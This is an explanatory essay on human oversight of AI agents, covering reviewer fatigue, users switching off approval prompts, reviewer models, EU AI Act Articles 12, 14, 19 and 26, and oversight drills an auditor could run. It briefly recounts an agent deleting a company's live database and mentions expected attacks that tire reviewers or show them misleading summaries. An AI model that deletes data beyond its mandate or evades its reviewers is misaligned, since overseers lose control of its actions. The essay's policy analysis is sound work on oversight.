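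Human review also seems to be getting thinner elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found that human comments per thousand lines had fallen by about half since early 2024, including on code without signs of AI use. The survey and interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) don't support the idea that using AI to help with reviewing removes the difficulty of keeping up. One reason no benefit is visible, the interviews suggest, may be that overloaded reviewers are the ones who turn to AI.

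More merged code doesn't necessarily mean more software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Among developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, coding activity rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. More new apps appeared in major app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces studied.

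They explain the gap with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Their estimate for AI-produced work and human effort is 0.25, which means that each is of limited use without the other. For one stage of production, with both inputs starting at 1 and given equal weight for illustration, output is

Y = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the AI-produced work that reaches the stage and H is the human effort available there. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of A raises it by only 26%, because people still have to do their part. Doubling both A and H doubles output.

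This fits the idea that human review limits what agents can achieve, but it doesn't isolate the effect of review, because the human effort in the model also includes merging changes, preparing releases and launching apps. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps found few users because they were poor or because people take time to discover them. Their data also omit software that companies build for internal use.

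### Where the checking goes

In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 83% said agents had reduced their workload and 72% said tasks took less mental effort. But 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both this level of demand and a lighter workload. Developers most often gave these ratings to reviewing code that wasn't their own (59%), keeping up with changes spread over several files or agents (58%), and not knowing whether the agent's work was right and finished (57%).

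These answers are compatible, because an agent can save a developer five hours of writing and add one hour of difficult reading, which leaves a shorter but more tiring day. Some developers consider this before delegating, and 38% did a task themselves when guiding and correcting an agent would have taken more effort. But people can misjudge how much time they save. Wu and colleagues cite a trial with early-2025 tools in which experienced developers believed AI had sped them up, although they took 19% longer.

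Supervision also suffers when developers are short of time. Half of the respondents sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This was more common among those who found approval requests and other interruptions demanding. The researchers recommend that managers count supervision as part of the job and leave enough time for it.

People keep supervising an agent even when they leave all the coding to it. In the real coding sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts. Users objected about as often when the agent wrote all the code as when people wrote some of it.

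*When Agents Act Unwatched* generalises this into what it calls the reduced-supervision paradox. An agent becomes more useful as people watch it less, but the organisation then depends more on whatever replaces watching. Before a run, someone has to decide what the agent may do. During the run, the system has to keep evidence and allow someone to intervene. Afterwards, someone has to check the result and repair any damage, and the organisation needs a way to hear complaints from the people affected. Few public descriptions of agents cover these later duties. Of the 63 documents audited for the paper, 4 clearly described an independent check of the results and 1 a way for people to challenge an action.

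The argument is convincing about where checking moves, but it doesn't show that the total work stays the same. In OpenAI's snapshot, a reviewer model took over all but 3 of the 720 decisions. People at OpenAI still have to write its policy, test it against attacks and monitor its refusals and delays, but they do this once for many users. Moving a check can therefore greatly reduce the work it requires.

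Delegation can also move work to people who never agreed to do it. Nobody at the subscription company checked the matching rule, so customer 4471 found the mistake and wrote in about it. Her time doesn't appear in the company's accounts, so a manager who looked only at those would overestimate what delegation had saved.

### When people switch oversight off

A check also has to be tolerable enough that people leave it on. Trębacz and colleagues describe three ways frequent approval requests weaken security. Some users switch to full access, which removes the sandbox and the prompts. Others write rules that allow almost anything, and a sizable minority inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". The rest may keep the prompts but approve commands they don't understand.

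Claude Code's users behave similarly. According to Anthropic, 62% have either used the mode that bypasses permissions or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. A reviewer model can also cause friction, through delays, false alarms or cost. One customer on OpenAI's forum asked why Auto-review's usage was so high and whether they could disable it. In August, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its individual and Team plans for the computing its reviewer uses, which removed one reason to disable the reviewer.

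OpenAI designed its code-reviewing model with this problem in mind. The model should report a possible bug only if the expected benefit is positive:

P(correct) × loss prevented − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × harm from a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would cost $100, checking a report takes $10 of a developer's time, and a false alarm does $20 of harm by making developers trust the tool less. A report with a 40% chance of being correct is then worth $18 on average, while one with a 20% chance is worth −$6, so the model should not make the second report. Trębacz and colleagues accept that the model will miss some bugs, because they expect developers to bypass a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Developers changed their code in response to about 53% of the model's comments. If a bug would cost $100,000, though, the same formula gives a positive value for a report with even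 a 1% chance of being correct.

Whether people keep a check switched on can matter more than its miss rate. Suppose a strict approval process misses 5% of dangerous actions and a more convenient one misses 10%. If people always keep the convenient process on but switch the strict one off for more than about 5% of their work, the convenient one stops more dangerous actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with approval prompts off, so a company that requires strict approval also needs to prevent employees from disabling it, or ask for approval rarely enough that they don't want to.

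## Should law require human approval or the ability to intervene?

A government that legally required human approval of agents' actions would have to prevent people at every regulated company from switching approval off, and decide years in advance which actions need it. It could instead require that people be able to understand, interrupt and overrule an agent, and let each company choose how. The European Union's AI Act mostly takes this second approach, but its oversight rules don't apply yet and will cover only some agents.

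### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those intended for hiring, education and the courts. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Four articles matter most here, summarised from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act:

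| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | People can oversee the system effectively while it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it; monitor the system; keep the logs it controls for the same minimum period; if the system may present a risk, suspend it and notify the authorities |

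Article 12 sets out what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and helping deployers monitor the system, but it specifies their contents only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces). Those logs must name the people who verified each match. Logs for other systems must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. It is unclear whether a log would meet that standard if it recorded each payment but not the query behind it.

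The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording on oversight. The people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
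- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve actions in advance. Article 14 requires this only for remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Even this rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Since the legislators wrote an approval rule for that case, they probably didn't intend a general one.

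The article may still require approval indirectly. Oversight has to match a system's risks and level of autonomy. If overseers must be able to reverse what an agent does, someone has to check its emails before they go out or hold them in a queue, because nobody can reverse an email once a customer has read it. A provider could reply that reversal isn't "appropriate" for emails. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the articles mean.

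Halting in a safe state is also harder for an agent than for a machine with a motor. If the manager stops the refund run after 57 payments, those customers have received money without an explanation and the other 83 have received nothing. To stop the run safely, the company needs a reliable list of what the agent has finished and must also stop any sub-agents.

### Which agents the Act covers, and from when

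The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of official answers, that the general definition of an AI system covers them, though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The duties above therefore apply to an agent only if it counts as high-risk, and a refund agent sold purely for billing probably doesn't.

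Agents sold for general office work are harder to classify. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. This reading could cover many general-purpose agents whose makers never had hiring or education in mind.

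Under the draft, agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the work among sub-agents, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*. Another firm, Arthur Cox, explains that human oversight is a condition of complying with those rules and doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. A company that repurposes a general agent for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, takes on the provider's duties.

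These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. Amendments that took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are, or help keep safe, certain regulated products.

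Legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Systems already on the market by the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption could matter a great deal for agents because a provider may replace the underlying model every few months, and how long some agents stay exempt will depend on whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

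Other rules already apply. Since August 2026, the Act's transparency rules have covered agents that interact with people, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists data protection, cybersecurity and product liability among the other areas of EU law that providers have to consider.

### Guidance outside the EU

Singapore's guidance is more specific about approval than the EU's law. The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends that organisations define points at which an agent needs a person's approval. It lists four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. In the refund run, the 140 emails would count as irreversible actions, and 140 refunds where the manager expected 30 could count as unusual behaviour. The authority also recommends running the off switch on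 a separate system that the agent can't tamper with.

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, puts more weight on being able to stop AI systems. Its governance framework calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" over highly autonomous operations. When the US standards agency NIST consulted companies on agent security, Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person, while Anthropic and Perplexity warned about approval fatigue.

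The broadest international agreement came from a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government institutes and academics, concluded that people can't approve every step when agents carry out long chains of actions. They want people to make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and sensitive an action is and whether it can be reversed. Between those points, people could monitor the agent, review its actions in batches or have another AI model help. Companies could relax approval requirements for an agent that has proved reliable.

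The contributors also want operators to be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent, and reverse its actions, at any time. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in would be responsible for halting it and undoing its effects. The contributors' consensus isn't law, and some of them work for companies that sell agents. The contributors acknowledge that the evidence behind their principles varies in strength.

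### The case for prescribed approvals

An approval rule is easy to check. Safin and Balta describe fixed checkpoints as "auditable by design". An inspector can find the step, confirm that the agent can't skip it and see who answered. Escalation is harder to inspect, because a run without a pause could mean that nothing was wrong or that the agent failed to notice a problem.

Involving a person not only assigns responsibility but can also make a decision more acceptable to those it affects. Safin and Balta cite research in which people considered decisions fully delegated to AI less fair than those in which a human took part, and therefore trusted the responsible official less. This is a reason to require a person to decide permit applications, for example, even if that person catches few errors.

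A vaguer standard also leaves companies to decide what it means. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Act's reliance on industry standards and providers' discretion could weaken the constraints on agents. A law requiring approval before an agent deletes a live database would leave much less room for interpretation.

But an inspector can confirm that an approval prompt exists without learning whether anyone reads it. Anthropic's testers refused just 13.6% of dangerous commands, yet they would have satisfied a rule that only required a person to answer. A predictable approval step also gives attackers a target. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that wear reviewers down with prompts or show them harmless-looking summaries.

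### The case for the ability to intervene

Anthropic argues that it is too early to mandate particular forms of oversight. It says that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and would gain from a flexible rule, but its prediction fits the evidence on approval fatigue.

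Anthropic's argument is strongest against a rule requiring human approval for every action. A law could instead require approval only for a short list of serious actions, and Anthropic recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. People would tire less if they had few requests to review, but no field trial has shown that they would then catch most of the dangerous actions.

A right to intervene has its own weakness, because an agent can do damage before anyone reacts. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed nine seconds, so a stop button would have helped only if someone was already watching and ready to press it. Paying a person to watch that closely removes much of the reason to delegate. The more a law relies on human intervention, the more it needs automatic safeguards, such as spending caps or delays, to give people time to act.

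Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters. Claude lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The loss came from many decisions, so an overseer who could override any one of them would still have needed to notice the pattern. They also point out that responsibility for an agent is spread among the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer, each of which may lack information that the others hold.

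Safin and Balta's framework could help narrow the dispute because it rates separately how much an agent can do and how much it does without people. An agent that can only read may work almost unsupervised even under strict rules, while one that makes payments or files final documents needs a person involved at the consequential steps. Under a law based on this distinction, a company could avoid approvals by giving its agent less power, for instance by having it save drafts that someone can still change.

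### What an auditor could test

Both kinds of rule would be more useful if an auditor could measure whether oversight works. The table sets out some possible tests:

| Rule | What paperwork can show | What a drill could measure |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves listed actions | The prompt exists, and a named person answered it | The share of planted dangerous requests that people refuse, and the share of harmless ones |
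| A person can intervene | The stop button exists, and someone trained is on duty | The time from the first wrong action until the agent and its sub-agents stop |
| The company keeps logs | Files go back at least six months | Whether staff can trace a randomly chosen action to its instruction and cause |

An approval drill can be small. If reviewers refuse all 29 of 29 planted requests, the auditor can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of requests like those. If they miss one, they have to refuse 45 out of 46 for the auditor to be as confident. Reviewers who did as badly as Anthropic's testers would have about one chance in 400 of catching all of the first three. The auditor also has to mix in harmless requests.

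The clock in a stop drill should start at the agent's first wrong action, so that the result includes the time people take to notice the problem and decide to stop the agent. If it starts when someone presses the button, almost any system will look fast. At two seconds per call, a stop five minutes into the refund run would come after all 140 payments and the first eight emails. A stop after one minute would come after 28 payments.

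Drills would also show whether the people named in a company's paperwork are involved in practice. Anthropic estimated from its own traffic that a person was involved in some way in 73% of agents' tool calls. It treats such figures as upper limits because the model that made the estimate sometimes counted human involvement where there was none. A regulator with only a company's written policy would know even less than Anthropic does about how often people are involved.

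The law would still have to set the minimum share of dangerous requests that a reviewer must refuse. Refusing 90% might be enough when the worst outcome is a mistaken $40 refund, but it would let through one in ten attempts to delete a hospital's patient records. The AI Act requires oversight to match the risk but sets no numbers, so regulators, standards bodies and eventually the courts will have to decide how often a reviewer may fail.
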